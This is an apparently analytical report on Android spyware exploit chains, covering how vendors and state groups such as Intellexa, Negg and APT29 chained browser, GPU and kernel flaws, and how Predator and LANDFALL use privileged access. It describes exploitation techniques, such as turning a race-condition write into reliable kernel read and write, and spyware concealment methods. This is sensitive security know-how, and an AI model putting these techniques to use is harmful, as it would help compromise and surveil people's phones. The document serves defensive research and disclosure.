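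The sound flaw, CVE-2023-0266, gave them that ability, but an app could not reach it. Lecigne describes it as reachable from the system user, and NVD's *CVE-2023-0266*, its entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, also describes an attacker starting from that account. Apps normally play and record sound through Android's audio services, so they don't need to send commands to the sound driver themselves. An attacker with only a compromised browser and the sound exploit could not have used the exploit.

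A single kernel flaw could have replaced both if an app could reach it and use it to read and write kernel memory. Vendors do use such flaws. Either the attackers did not have one that worked on these phones, or they had one and saved it for targets where the less valuable combination would fail. Google gives no explanation. The first possibility seems simpler to me, but the published evidence fits both.

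### How an unreliable write became a dependable one

The part of the chain that Jenkins analysed starts in system_server, with the sound flaw. Android's 64-bit kernels still accept requests from older 32-bit programs, through a compatibility layer that duplicates some of the regular code instead of calling it. In 2017, Linux developers reorganised the sound code and moved a lock, which stops two operations from working on the same data at once. They updated only the 64-bit code, so the 32-bit version lost its lock, and one operation could delete an item while another was still using it.

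The lock was missing for both reading and writing. In March 2021, another reorganisation of the code happened to restore it for writing. The developers did not realise that they had fixed a security flaw, so the change never reached Android's kernels. The attackers exploited the missing lock for writing in December 2022. Linux did not restore the lock for reading until January 2023.

Google counts CVE-2023-0266 as a zero-day, as it does the epoll flaw, although a change that would have stopped this exploit had been public in Linux for 21 months. By December 2022, developers had therefore fixed every flaw that gave the attackers more access after the renderer. Chrome's developers had fixed the first, Arm the second, and Linux developers, unknowingly, the third. It isn't known whether the attackers found the sound flaw through the 2021 change or independently.

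The use-after-free flaw was of little use to the attackers by itself. They had to get their own data into the freed memory before the kernel used it again, and Android blocks several of the usual methods. They did this with functions of the Mali graphics driver, which is unrelated to the flaw in the kernel's sound code. Jenkins considers the technique particularly powerful on Android because so many of the alternatives no longer work there.

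The attackers also needed kernel addresses, which they got from the leak in the Mali driver, CVE-2023-26083. The driver had a performance-tracing feature that recorded graphics activity across the whole phone and labelled items with their real kernel addresses, and unprivileged programs could read these records. The feature also let the attackers place a small amount of their own data at an address they knew. Google reported the problem to Arm in January 2023, and Arm closed the feature to unprivileged programs.

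With these pieces the attackers could get the kernel to accept forged data as a genuine part of the sound system. They used the forgery to make one of the kernel's regular functions copy their data to an address they had chosen. They could instead have tried to take over the kernel's execution directly, by making it jump to an address of their choice. Jenkins doesn't say why they didn't. A plausible reason is that many Android kernels check where such jumps may lead, and using a function for roughly its normal purpose avoids that check.

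The attackers could now write to a kernel memory address of their choice, but for each write they had to win the race again and get the right data into the freed memory in time. This made the technique poorly suited to installing an implant, which takes many reads and writes, because a failed attempt to corrupt kernel memory can crash the phone.

Because the write was unreliable, the attackers used it only to set up a more reliable way to access kernel memory. They first aimed it at data that a program can check with an ordinary request to the kernel, so they could tell whether an attempt had worked. Then they altered the kernel's record of which functions handle requests for one Android feature. After that, normal read and write requests to that feature gave them access to kernel memory at any address they chose, without depending on a race. Jenkins describes this method as deterministic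 and highly reliable.

Much of the work in this kernel stage came after finding the flaw. A developer who had shown only that the sound code could misuse freed memory would still have needed a way to control that memory, a source of addresses and a way to make the access reliable. The Mali graphics driver, which had already given the attackers their way into system_server, supplied the first two. Jenkins singles out graphics drivers as an opportunity for attackers because their code quality and maintenance vary.

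The division also has a practical advantage for a vendor, because the later code does not depend on how the exploit gained reliable access. If a patch had closed the sound flaw, the developers could have kept most of the later code and looked for another flaw that gave them a rough first write.

### One chain, several phone models

An exploit like this does not run unchanged on every phone that has the flaws. Jenkins notes that the altered record differed from device to device, and shows the version for the Galaxy S10. It probably differed because Samsung's models run different kernel builds. A function the attackers wanted to reuse may be at a different address on another model, take its data in a different form or not exist at all. The developers would have had to prepare each version separately and, presumably, test it on that model.

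The chain could not work on Samsung phones with Qualcomm graphics, because the attackers used the Mali driver for three different purposes. They may have had another way to attack those phones. Google Threat Analysis Group attributes another zero-day to Variston, CVE-2023-33063, which it lists as a flaw in Qualcomm's Adreno graphics that attackers exploited on Android. Google has not published a chain that contains it.

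Differences between phones may also explain why Jenkins's description of the final stage leaves out the sixth flaw, the information leak in Samsung's kernel. Lecigne reports that the attackers used several information leaks while exploiting the Mali and sound flaws, but Jenkins describes only the Mali leak. Jenkins calls the chain he analysed one of several, so the Samsung leak may belong to a version for other models. It could equally have helped with the earlier step into system_server, which his analysis does not cover.

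### N-days at the hardest boundaries

Jenkins observes in his conclusion that the attackers relied on n-days to get past the hardest security boundaries. He doesn't name the boundaries, but the attackers used the two n-days to escape the renderer's sandbox and then get into system_server. His observation still holds after the correction about CVE-2022-4262, though it now applies to only two of the first three steps.

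The attackers may have chosen n-days because they were available, rather than because those boundaries were hard. A vendor with few zero-days would sensibly use a published flaw wherever one still worked and save its zero-days for the other steps. Samsung's delays happened to leave published flaws open at both of these steps. Either way, the delays saved the attackers from having to find or buy two more exploits, including one for the browser's sandbox, which Chrome's developers have spent years working on.

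Installing updates would not have helped the targets much. Lecigne reports that the chain worked against Samsung's latest browser and firmware, and Amnesty International says it could compromise a fully patched Samsung phone. Yet Lecigne also writes that the chains in his post would not have affected people with fully updated devices, and he notes that Pixel phones were protected from the January 2023 update onwards.

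Samsung could have broken the chain at two points with fixes that other companies had already written. Updating its browser to Chromium 105 would have removed the sandbox-escape flaw. Applying Arm's January 2022 driver fix would have closed the route the attackers used into system_server, which they needed to reach the flaw in the kernel's sound subsystem.

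## Do the chains of other vendors and operators follow the same order?

Google's researchers have described five more Android chains that all end in the kernel but reach it by different routes. In three, the attackers went from the renderer into the GPU process and then attacked the kernel. In another, they went directly from the renderer into the kernel, and in the oldest, they started from an installed app.

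| Chain | Starting point | Step in between | Kernel stage | Who Google links to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung sample, late 2020 | An installed app | System user, through a file-access flaw | Samsung's display driver | An unnamed surveillance vendor |
| Chain with CVE-2021-0920, 2021 | Renderer of a phone maker's browser | None | Linux socket code | Wintego Systems |
| Italy, Malaysia and Kazakhstan, November 2022 | Chrome's renderer | GPU process, through a flaw in Chrome | Arm's Mali driver | Negg Group |
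| Adreno chain, in Google's review of 2025 | Chrome's renderer | GPU process, through Qualcomm's graphics library | Qualcomm's graphics driver | Nobody named |
| Mali chain, in Google's review of 2025 | Chrome's renderer | GPU process, through Arm's graphics library | Linux timer code | Nobody named |

Some of this agreement comes from selection, because a chain can only appear in such a table if researchers recover its last stage, which they often don't. The table is therefore better evidence of how attackers reach the kernel than of how often they try to.

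### A small vendor's chain

In November 2022 Google found links sent by SMS to phones in Italy, Malaysia and Kazakhstan. The links opened a page that ran exploits for Android or the iPhone, then redirected the browser to a real website, such as the parcel-tracking page of the Italian courier BRT. Lecigne reports that the Android chain targeted phones with an Arm graphics chip and a version of Chrome older than 106.

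The attackers took over the renderer with a type confusion flaw, CVE-2022-3723. They then entered the GPU process through CVE-2022-4135, a Chrome flaw that affected only Android. The third exploit raised their privileges through CVE-2022-38181, a flaw in Arm's Mali driver. Google never obtained the final payload, so it isn't known what the spyware did with this access.

Only the GPU flaw was still a zero-day when Google discovered the chain. Chrome's developers had fixed the renderer flaw in October, and Arm had fixed the driver flaw in August, but phone makers were slow to adopt Arm's fix. A similar delay let the attackers in the Emirates exploit a different flaw in the same driver a month after the November attack. Lecigne couldn't tell whether the November attackers had their Mali exploit before anyone reported the flaw to Arm.

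Lecigne named no vendor in 2023. A year later Google Threat Analysis Group linked the campaign to Negg Group, a small Italian company founded in 2013 that sells spyware called VBiss. It had seen Negg's infection links in the same three countries, and its list of vendors' zero-days puts both Chrome flaws under Negg's name. The list does not include CVE-2022-38181, presumably because Arm had already fixed it. Anyone who reconstructed this chain from the list would find two browser flaws and no sign of its kernel stage. (Negg's entry does contain an earlier Mali flaw, so the company had apparently attacked that driver before.)

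Negg, a small company with full chains for both Android and the iPhone, may not have developed everything itself. Its iPhone exploit bypassed one of Apple's protections with the same technique as Predator's, and a function in both exploits had the same name. Lecigne suggests that vendors may be sharing exploits and techniques. The Chrome flaw CVE-2022-3723 also appears in Google's list under Candiru, an Israeli vendor. This overlap is weaker evidence of sharing than the function name, because two vendors can find the same flaw independently but are less likely to choose the same odd name.

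### Starting from an app

The late 2020 chain for Samsung phones has no browser stage. Stone analysed a library that an Android app would have loaded. Google believes the chain belonged to a commercial surveillance vendor but hasn't named one, and none of the chain's three flaws is in Google's 2024 list. The researchers probably found the exploits while the developers were still testing them, so the sample is good evidence of what the vendor could build, but it isn't evidence that anyone used the chain against a target.

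An attacker who starts from an app does not need browser exploits. Stone notes that Google had seen other campaigns in 2022 that began with an app.

All three flaws were in software that Samsung had added to Android:

- CVE-2021-25337 was a missing access check in Samsung's clipboard service, which runs in system_server. It let any app read and write files that Android would normally keep from it.
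- CVE-2021-25369 was an information leak. Android lets only privileged processes read the kernel's log, but Samsung copied the log to a file with weaker protection, and the attackers got kernel addresses from it.
- CVE-2021-25370 was a use-after-free in the driver for the display hardware, and was the last flaw the attackers needed for kernel read and write.

The attackers used the clipboard flaw four times in the chain. In one of these, they got a text-to-speech app that Samsung had preinstalled with the system user's rights to load their code. This let them obtain the kernel addresses, which an ordinary app could not have done in the same way. The Emirates attackers also became the system user before they took over the kernel, but they did it through the graphics driver.

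The middle step also limited which phones the chain could infect. It worked only on Samsung phones with the company's own Exynos chips, which Samsung sold in Europe and Africa but not in the United States or China. Some Exynos phones with the right kernel, including the Galaxy A51, which Stone gives as an example, had a newer text-to-speech app that would not load the attackers' code. A working kernel exploit would not have been enough on the A51, because the attackers would have needed another way to become the system user.

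Samsung fixed all three flaws in March 2021 and rated both the clipboard flaw and the leak as moderate. Each rating is defensible for a flaw on its own, but phone owners could not tell from the ratings that a spyware vendor had combined the two with a third flaw to take over the kernel. Samsung also did not disclose in its release notes at the time whether attackers had exploited a flaw. It has since promised to include that information.

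### From the renderer straight into the kernel

*Monitoring Surveillance Vendors*, a presentation by Jin, Resell and colleagues, describes two full Android chains that Google found in 2021 and attributed to different vendors. One is the October 2021 Predator chain, which used the epoll flaw. The other began with old Chrome flaws that a phone maker had not fixed in its own browser. The presentation identifies the phone maker only as "OEM X".

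The attackers then went directly from the renderer into the kernel. The slides list two kernel flaws for this step under the heading of sandbox escapes. One is Bad Binder, from 2019, and the other is an unnamed zero-day, evidently CVE-2021-0920, whose exploit takes up most of the presentation. A diagram of the same chain labels this step "local privilege escalation". Both labels are correct because one kernel exploit both escaped the sandbox and escalated privileges, as in the Predator chain.

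Jin and colleagues call the exploit for CVE-2021-0920 the most complicated Android kernel exploit that attackers used in 2021. The flaw is a race condition in the code that lets programs pass open files to one another through sockets. If the kernel cleaned up unused sockets at the wrong moment, a program could receive data whose memory the kernel had already freed. The attackers had to set up complicated conditions and hit a very small window of time to get this use-after-free, and then turn it into the ability to read and write kernel memory.

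The developers did this in two different ways, one for the phone maker's older models and one for models from around 2020. Both versions got kernel addresses through the same flaw, so unlike the Emirates attackers, the developers did not need a separate information leak. The kernel's defences differed between the models, so the developers wrote something close to two exploits for this one flaw. A test that counts flaws or uses a single kernel build would miss much of this work.

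Someone had found the bug in 2016 and proposed a fix, but the Linux developers did not accept it. Google still treats the flaw as a zero-day, which is reasonable because no fix was available. Linux developers usually discuss patches in public, so the attackers could have learned of the flaw from the rejected patch, though there is no evidence that they did.

The presentation names no vendor. Google's 2024 list puts both CVE-2021-0920 and Bad Binder under Wintego Systems, a pairing that fits the chain well. Bad Binder alone would be weak evidence, because the list also puts it under Intellexa and NSO Group, the Israeli company behind the Pegasus spyware.

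This vendor and Intellexa used their zero-days at opposite ends of the chain. Intellexa used one against an up-to-date Chrome and relied on the epoll flaw, which Linux had already fixed, for the kernel. The attackers who used CVE-2021-0920 avoided having to exploit an up-to-date browser and put a great deal of effort into the kernel. Which stage is hardest seems to depend at least as much on what the phone maker has left unpatched as on Android's design.

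### Escapes through the graphics software

The two chains in Google's review of 2025 follow the same order as Negg's. One chain used CVE-2024-0519 against the renderer, CVE-2025-27038 to get into the GPU process and CVE-2023-33106 against Qualcomm's graphics driver in the kernel. The other used CVE-2025-5419 against the renderer, CVE-2025-6558 to get out of the sandbox and CVE-2025-38352 against the Linux kernel's timer code.

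Charrier and colleagues don't say who was behind either chain. Google had earlier seen attackers use CVE-2023-33106 with Epeius, spyware from the Italian vendor Cy4Gate. This could point to Cy4Gate, but several vendors can exploit the same flaw, as with Bad Binder. It is also unclear when attackers used the Adreno chain, whose flaws have CVE numbers from three different years. They may have used old exploits on outdated phones in 2025, or used the chain earlier, before researchers identified the middle flaw.

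The two later chains differ from Negg's mainly in the middle step, where the attackers entered Chrome's GPU process. Negg's attackers used a flaw in Chrome itself, while the later ones used flaws in the chip maker's graphics library, which, unlike the driver, runs outside the kernel. Chrome loads this library in the GPU process, and a web page can send it work through the browser's standard graphics functions. CVE-2025-27038 was a use-after-free in the library for Qualcomm's Adreno chips. CVE-2025-6558 let attackers write past the end of a buffer in the library for Arm's Mali chips.

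These two flaws fit a wider pattern. Every browser sandbox escape that researchers identified in 2025 was specific to an operating system or graphics processor, rather than generic to the browser. Charrier and colleagues describe five: the Adreno and Mali flaws, one in the Android Runtime, one specific to Chrome on Windows and one specific to Apple's graphics system. Their examples of the older, generic kind are CVE-2021-37973, which Predator's operators used in September 2021, and two flaws from 2023.

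"Generic" here describes where an escape works, which is not always determined by whose code contains the mistake. On Windows, Chrome failed to check certain special values that Windows uses to refer to processes and other objects. On Apple devices, ANGLE, a Chromium component that translates graphics commands for the underlying system, gave that system the wrong buffer size. Both are partly mistakes by the browser's developers, but Charrier and colleagues count them as specific because each depended on how one operating system behaves.

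Five escapes are a small sample, and the finding covers only those that someone caught. Browsers accounted for less than a tenth of the zero-days Google counted in 2025, down sharply from 2021 and 2022. Google takes this as a sign that browser hardening works, but also thinks attackers have become better at hiding. A vendor with a generic escape, which works on nearly every phone, would have good reason to use it sparingly. The shift is probably real, since it fits the work Chrome's developers have put into the sandbox, but one year of data is not enough to show that generic escapes have disappeared.

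The sandbox escape and the kernel stage still give attackers different levels of access. An attacker who exploits the graphics library gets only the rights of the GPU process, and in both chains the attackers still needed a kernel flaw after that. However, the work for the two stages has become more alike. In the Adreno chain, both the escape and the kernel exploit targeted Qualcomm's graphics software, so a team that knew this software well could have worked on both. The escape now also depends on the phone's chip, which used to be mainly a problem for the kernel stage. The Mali chain is the clearest example, because its escape limited it to phones with Arm's GPUs, while its last flaw was in ordinary Linux code that phones with other chips also run.

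The similarity also makes reports easier to misread. Journalists often call both the library and the driver "the GPU driver", so readers can easily mistake a flaw in the library for a kernel flaw and misjudge whether a chain reached the kernel. For example, *Hackers used Chrome and Snapdragon GPU flaws to hack Android phones* (Sharma, 2026) describes CVE-2025-27038 as a driver bug, while Charrier and colleagues place it in the library.

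Google could block the Mali escape in Chrome by making ANGLE reject the sequence of commands that caused it, so Chrome users did not have to wait for an update from their phone maker. The fix for the Adreno flaw came with Android's August 2025 security bulletin, and attackers were still targeting phones without it a year later.

### State groups with vendors' exploits

Groups other than vendors also use these chains. Google has moderate confidence that the 2023 and 2024 attacks through Mongolian government websites are linked to APT29, a group that works for Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. A Google spokesperson told The Record that this was the first time Google had seen the group use the same exploits as surveillance vendors.

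The resemblance varies from exploit to exploit. Lecigne found that the iPhone exploit triggered its flaw in exactly the same way as an exploit Intellexa had used in September 2023, and that the two shared supporting code, which strongly suggests a common author or supplier. The Chrome exploit for Android used CVE-2024-5274, which NSO Group had exploited as a zero-day. The attackers had adapted NSO's exploit, which worked on Chrome 107 to 124, and their version worked only on 121 to 123. To escape the sandbox, they used an exploit for CVE-2024-4671 that resembled Intellexa's exploit for a different flaw, CVE-2021-37973.

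Google does not know how the attackers got the exploits, or whether Intellexa or NSO knowingly sold them to Russia. The attackers could also have bought them from a shared supplier, stolen them, or captured them during an attack.

The Android chain stopped after the sandbox escape. Lecigne writes that he would normally have expected another exploit to raise the attackers' privileges. Instead, they ran a small program that copied Chrome's cookies, passwords, history and stored card details. They did not need a kernel exploit because all of this data belonged to Chrome. They still needed the sandbox escape because Chrome keeps different websites in separate renderers, and a compromised renderer can't read other sites' cookies.

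A similar campaign came to light in October 2026. The French security company Sekoia found exploits on the website of a Ukrainian gas producer and then on others. From 27 August to 3 September, the attackers also controlled the tracking script of Plerdy, a Ukrainian analytics service that thousands of websites use. Those websites include ones connected to Ukraine's army, special forces and drone makers, according to Mediasat's *Hackers hijacked Ukraine’s Plerdy tracker to target phones* (2026). Nobody has published how many phones the attackers compromised.

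Sekoia attributes the campaign to APT29 with moderate to high confidence. It cites traces of an earlier APT29 operation on one of the websites, similarities with the Mongolian attacks and the focus on Ukraine, according to Help Net Security's *Russian hackers target iOS and Android users with n-day exploits* (2026).

On Android the attackers used CVE-2026-3910, a V8 flaw, and then the Adreno flaw CVE-2025-27038. Mediasat reports that Google had fixed the V8 flaw in March 2026. A phone was therefore vulnerable only if its copy of Chrome was at least five months old and the phone also lacked a graphics fix from the year before. The attackers presumably expected to find enough such phones to justify the effort, particularly because their script reached the visitors of thousands of websites.

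APT29 may have reused the middle of the Adreno chain in Google's review and put a newer renderer exploit in front of it, but nobody has published a comparison of the two Adreno exploits. Reuse would fit Sekoia's view, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *APT29 Watering Holes Target Unpatched iPhones and Android Devices*, that the group got its exploits from a third party. However, a capable group could have written its own once the fix was out. The evidence for a third-party source is better for the iPhone attacks, which used DarkSword, an exploit kit that Sekoia suspects a surveillance vendor developed. Google had already seen several unrelated groups use it.

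It is not entirely clear whether this Android chain included a kernel exploit. Accounts of Sekoia's findings mention two flaws, and if Charrier and colleagues are right about the Adreno flaw, neither is in the kernel. The attackers' program, which Sekoia calls AndroSnitch, mostly took Chrome's data, as in Mongolia. But it also took the file in which Android stores Wi-Fi passwords, which Chrome's processes should not be able to read. The attackers may have had another exploit that the accounts leave out, or the program may have tried to copy the file and failed on most phones. Spyware developers do make such mistakes. The spyware that followed the CVE-2021-0920 exploit also looked for a Wi-Fi file, but Jin and colleagues noticed that its developers had misspelled the file's name.

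Sekoia expects state groups to reuse vendors' exploits more often, because a ready-made chain of n-days lowers the cost of an attack and the skill it requires. The two campaigns support this for the browser stages, but no one has shown that a state group reused a vendor's Android kernel exploit in either campaign.

### When only the flaw is known

Much less than this is public about many flaws. In March 2026 Google warned of "limited, targeted exploitation" of CVE-2026-21385, a memory-corruption flaw in the graphics software of more than 200 Qualcomm chipsets. Google's Android security team had reported it to Qualcomm in December 2025, and Qualcomm told its customers in February. Computer Weekly's *Zero-day in Android phone chips under active attack* interprets Google's wording as a hint at state-linked surveillance, because many earlier phone zero-days turned out to be used for it. Google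 has not identified the attackers, their targets or any other flaws the attackers used.

It is hard to say what the flaw was used for without seeing the rest of the chain. Attackers have used one flaw in Qualcomm's graphics software to escape the browser's sandbox and another to take over the kernel, and a short public description would fit either use. They could also have exploited this flaw from an installed app, without a browser.

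A flaw in the modem of Google's Pixel phones, CVE-2026-58704, is even harder to fit into this order. Google confirmed in September 2026 that attackers had used it against some owners. According to Mediasat's *Google признала взлом части смартфонов Pixel через ранее неизвестную уязвимость* (2026), it let them break out of the modem's isolated environment and reach other data on the phone, possibly without any action by the owner. The attackers must already have had some control of the modem, which suggests at least one earlier exploit. Such a chain would escape the modem's sandbox without going through a renderer or GPU process. Google has not said whether the chain continued into the kernel.

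## What does kernel access give the operator, and when can spyware do without it?

APT29 could stop at the sandbox escape in Mongolia because the data it wanted was stored by Chrome. Customers who pay for full spyware expect more than browser data. A leaked Intellexa brochure that Amnesty International examined advertises access to encrypted Signal and WhatsApp chats, emails, stored passwords, contacts, call logs, locations, screenshots and camera photos, and the ability to switch on the microphone. The spyware also has to stay hidden and, ideally, keep working after the owner restarts the phone.

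Spyware can do part of this as an ordinary app. Cisco Talos notes that spyware with few privileges usually collects contacts, calls and text messages through Android's standard functions, which require the user's permission. A fake messaging app could plausibly ask for access to the microphone and contact list. But no such permission gives access to Signal's private storage, so an operator needs more privileges than an ordinary app has to read the chats stored there.

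### Predator works from inside Android's own processes

On an infected Android phone, Predator runs alongside ALIEN, the loader that downloads and starts it. Lecigne and Resell report that ALIEN also runs inside several privileged processes and carries out Predator's commands there, such as recording audio, hiding apps and adding certificates.

It needs several processes because no single one has all the rights the spyware wants. SELinux restricts even powerful processes to what their normal job requires. ALIEN therefore begins in zygote, the process from which Android starts nearly all the others. Zygote has to give each new app its own user ID and SELinux rules, so it can switch to most user IDs and to other sets of rules. Talos found that ALIEN uses this to get into processes with the particular rights it needs:

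| Process | Its normal job | What ALIEN does there |
|---|---|---|
| zygote | Starts apps and system_server | Downloads and starts Predator, and moves into other processes |
| system_server | Runs Android's core services | Hides chosen apps and can stop them from starting after a restart |
| installd | Manages the folders where apps keep their data | Opens 26 folders of app data and media to other processes |
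| audioserver | Handles sound | Copies sound from the microphone and from calls, including internet calls |

The parts then have to work together. For example, SELinux blocks zygote from making network connections, so code running there can't send a recording to the operator. Instead, ALIEN puts the audio in memory it shares with Predator, which saves it and sends it out. The two also exchange commands through Android's usual system for messages between processes, so their communication doesn't appear in network traffic.

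ALIEN's activity in installd exposes other apps' files. The spyware searches the folders of WhatsApp, Telegram, Signal, Viber, Skype and WeChat, among others, and copies the databases in which Android keeps contacts, calls and text messages. End-to-end encryption is little help because it protects messages as they travel between phones, and the spyware is on the phone that decrypts them.

Everything listed in the table happens outside the kernel. The attackers needed the kernel flaw earlier, to put ALIEN into privileged processes they could not otherwise enter. Talos thinks the access gained through the epoll flaw would be enough for most of Predator's functions, which run with system-level rights.

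This may understate how much Predator uses the kernel, because Talos did not have the component that probably reads and writes kernel memory, or the module that it believes contains the core functions. Talos suspects that this module tracks location, uses the camera and makes the phone appear to switch off. Any of these functions could use the kernel directly, as some of Predator's surveillance functions on the iPhone do.

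Predator's developers also chose not to use all the access they had. The spyware can add its own certificate to the phone to decrypt the browser's traffic. It adds the certificate only to the list the user controls, even though it has high enough privileges to try the system's list. Talos points out that a mistake at the system level could make the phone unstable and alert the owner, while the user's list gives the spyware what it needs in the browser.

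Concealment depends on limiting the spyware's use of the phone's resources as well as on privileges, because a kernel exploit would not stop an owner from noticing a hot phone with a flat battery. According to the leaked Intellexa document from 2020, Predator adjusts what it sends, and when, based on the battery level, whether the phone is charging and whether it is on Wi-Fi. It also limits how much storage the stolen data can take up.

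### On Samsung phones, kernel read and write is not full control

On a standard Linux kernel, an attacker who can write to kernel memory can become root by changing the record of which user owns their process. Samsung has added protections that stop this and other simple methods. Pazukhin, of the device-security company Jamf, writes that such attempts on a Galaxy phone crash the kernel and restart the phone.

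Much of this protection relies on a hypervisor, a layer of software with more privileges than the kernel. The hypervisor keeps its own map of the phone's memory and can make parts of that memory read-only, even for the kernel. If the kernel tries to change them, the processor stops the operation and passes control to the hypervisor, which blocks the change. An attacker who controls the kernel therefore can't simply switch this protection off.

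Pazukhin describes four protections, each for something an attacker would want to change:

- **Real-time Kernel Protection (RKP)** guards the page tables, which determine what memory each process can use. An attacker who could edit them freely could give an ordinary process access to the kernel's memory.
- **Kernel Data Protection (KDP)** guards the records of each process's user ID and privileges, along with the data that controls SELinux. The kernel has to ask the hypervisor to change a process's privileges, and the hypervisor checks the request.
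- **Defeat Exploit (DEFEX)** limits what a process can do after it becomes root. A signed list, which the phone loads when it starts, determines which programs may perform sensitive operations such as loading new kernel code. A spyware app would not be on the list.
- **JOPP and ROPP** protect the order in which the kernel runs its own code. The kernel stores certain code addresses in scrambled form, so if an attacker replaces one with an ordinary address, it unscrambles to nonsense and the kernel crashes.

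These protections mostly prevent changes, so an attacker who can read kernel memory may still be able to take secrets from it, which Horn listed as one use of kernel control. Becoming root, turning off SELinux or running new code in the kernel takes more work.

Samsung phones are still vulnerable to kernel exploits despite the protections. Jamf has seen attackers get around them, and Google caught Predator's complete chain on an up-to-date Samsung phone in 2021. But a developer who has kernel read and write on a Samsung phone may still have a substantial part of the work left, and that part will differ on another maker's phone.

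### From the renderer to system_server

CVE-2025-48543, an Android Runtime flaw that Intellexa exploited, let attackers move from Chrome's renderer to system_server without a kernel exploit. Charrier and colleagues trace it to how the runtime rebuilds objects from data sent by another process. The runtime accepted some object types that it should never have created, which led to a use-after-free. A compromised renderer could get such data to system_server, where the attackers' code then ran with system-level rights.

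Tenable's *CVE-2025-48543* notes that this step needs no action from the user. The attackers still had to control the renderer first. The only other 2025 flaw on Intellexa's list is CVE-2025-6554, in V8. The Hacker News reports that attackers used it in Saudi Arabia in June 2025. The two flaws could form a chain from a web page to system_server, but no one has reported that attackers combined them, or what came next if they did.

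Google's table, which Red Hot Cyber reproduces, doesn't show whether a kernel exploit followed. It gives the runtime flaw and the epoll flaw the same combined label, but this doesn't mean both exploits gave the attackers the same amount of control.

With access to system_server alone, Predator could hide apps, since ALIEN already does that there. Whether it could also read chat apps' files is less certain, because ALIEN did this through installd. But system_server normally sends installd its requests, so an attacker might get some of the same access indirectly. Intellexa's developers may have found a way to do this, or may have used another exploit to read the files.

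In the chain that Lecigne describes, the attackers in the Emirates went on from system_server to the kernel. They would hardly have used a zero-day for this step if system access had been enough for their spyware. This is good evidence that their implant needed kernel access, but another vendor could design one that needs less.

Other attackers have also gained privileges through Android's own software. Mishcon de Reya's *Android framework under fire from latest zero-day (CVE-2025-48595)* (2026) reports that Google confirmed attacks on a flaw in the Android Framework, the layer between apps and the operating system. The flaw affects Android 14 to 16 and lets an attacker who already has code on the phone gain more privileges. Nobody has said publicly who used it or how much access they gained, so the attacks show only that this route is still useful.

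### LANDFALL started with the photos

The suspicious images found on VirusTotal carried a simpler attack on Samsung phones. They exploited CVE-2025-21042, a flaw that let attackers write outside the memory reserved for a picture. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found spyware inside the images and named it LANDFALL.

The file names suggest that the targets received the images over WhatsApp, but the exploit attacked a Samsung service rather than WhatsApp itself. WhatsApp adds the pictures it downloads to MediaStore, Android's shared collection of photos and videos. The Samsung service regularly scans that collection to provide AI features for other Samsung apps. When the service opened the malicious image, the attackers' code ran with the service's privileges. Google Project Zero (2025) confirmed the target from the exploit's last step, which saved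 the spyware in a folder that only this service can write to.

Unit 42 thinks the LANDFALL attack may have needed no action from the target. Google's researchers are more cautious because WhatsApp is not supposed to download images from unknown senders automatically. The target would normally have had to tap the picture, and Google's researchers found no evidence that the attackers had a way around this. Unit 42 points to a similar attack on iPhones that used a WhatsApp flaw, but it found no previously unknown WhatsApp flaw in the LANDFALL case. The evidence therefore better fits an attack that needed one tap.

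The two teams also differ on whether the flaw was a zero-day. Unit 42 says it was, and the first image appeared about nine months before Samsung fixed the flaw in April 2025. Charrier and colleagues say Google has not confirmed that it was a zero-day. They don't explain why, but a file on VirusTotal doesn't prove that the exploit worked against anyone. Samsung did not give the flaw a CVE number until September 2025.

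A single flaw was enough because the Samsung service opened images from strangers without a sandbox. Its image library was written in C++, where memory errors are common, and the service could reach every photo and video in MediaStore. Charrier and colleagues note that this combination breaks the "Rule of 2", a guideline that code should not combine untrusted data, an unsafe language and high privileges. The library also lacked protections that stop attackers from redirecting a program's execution. Google Project Zero believes memory tagging, a hardware feature that catches many memory errors, would probably have stopped the exploit in its current form.

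Google's Pixel 9 decodes some media in a sandbox. Google Project Zero (2026) built a test attack on the phone that started in a sandboxed decoder and needed no action from the user. To get further, the researchers used a flaw in a driver that the decoder could reach. Samsung's service had no such barrier between the malicious image and the owner's photos.

### Did LANDFALL stop there?

Google Project Zero concludes that exploits like this one can be useful without being part of a long chain. Access to all of a person's photos and videos is valuable to a spyware operator by itself. They could include pictures of documents, screenshots of conversations and images that other people have sent.

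LANDFALL's developers planned to collect more than that. In the loader, which runs first, Unit 42 found references to recording calls and microphone audio, tracking the phone's location, and collecting contacts, text messages and browsing history. The loader lacks most of the code for these functions, which suggests it was meant to download further components. Much of this data lies outside MediaStore, so the operator would probably have needed more rights than the image service had.

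The images also carried a tool that could load new SELinux policy rules from an outside source and add them to the running system, which would let the spyware do things Android normally forbids. An image-scanning service lacks permission to make such changes. The loader also checks whether it is running as root and adjusts some of its behaviour if it is.

Both features suggest that the developers expected to have higher privileges at some point, but they don't show how the attackers would have obtained those privileges. Unit 42 has found no other exploits from the campaign and has not analysed the spyware's later components. The further privilege escalation is therefore an inference, and no one has recovered an exploit that performs it. Such an exploit, if it existed, could have targeted the kernel or a privileged Android process.

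A more ordinary explanation is that the developers used the same loader in several attacks, including some where an earlier exploit had already given them root. Unit 42 thinks some unused functions in the loader may be left over from older versions. The policy tool is harder to explain this way. The loader unpacks the tool into the image service's own folder, and does so only when running in what Unit 42 calls interactive mode. The exploit that Google Project Zero analysed started the loader in that mode, which makes it more likely that the attackers meant to use the tool in this campaign.

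The missing exploit may have been on the attackers' server. The loader contacts the server for up to two hours to fetch the next component, which it runs with access to the policy tool. An operator could have sent a privilege-escalation exploit at this point, perhaps only to phones that seemed worth the risk. The spyware was built for Galaxy S22 to S24 models and two Samsung folding phones, so changing SELinux would probably also have required getting past KDP.

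Google's and Unit 42's accounts are consistent. One flaw was enough to reach the photos, and the spyware's developers had prepared for further access. Nobody outside the operation knows whether they ever gained it, or how often.

The loader's internal name is "Bridge Head", almost the same name as the implant in the Emirates campaign. Unit 42 doesn't treat this as proof of a connection, because several spyware companies use the name for the first part of their software. It has not attributed LANDFALL to any vendor.

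### What system access lacks

None of the published cases shows a complete spyware product running with system_server's rights alone. The middle column of this comparison is therefore the least certain:

| What the operator wants | An ordinary app | system_server | Kernel read and write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats stored by other apps | No | Uncertain, since ALIEN used installd | Yes, through a process that can reach them |
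| Microphone and calls | Microphone, if the user allows it | Probably the microphone, but ALIEN recorded calls from audioserver | Yes, through audioserver |
| Concealment | Can pose as a harmless app | Can hide apps from the owner | Can also hide code inside other trusted processes |
| Freedom from SELinux | No | No | Possible, but Samsung's KDP guards against it |
| Survival after a restart | Yes, if it stays installed | Not shown | Not by itself |

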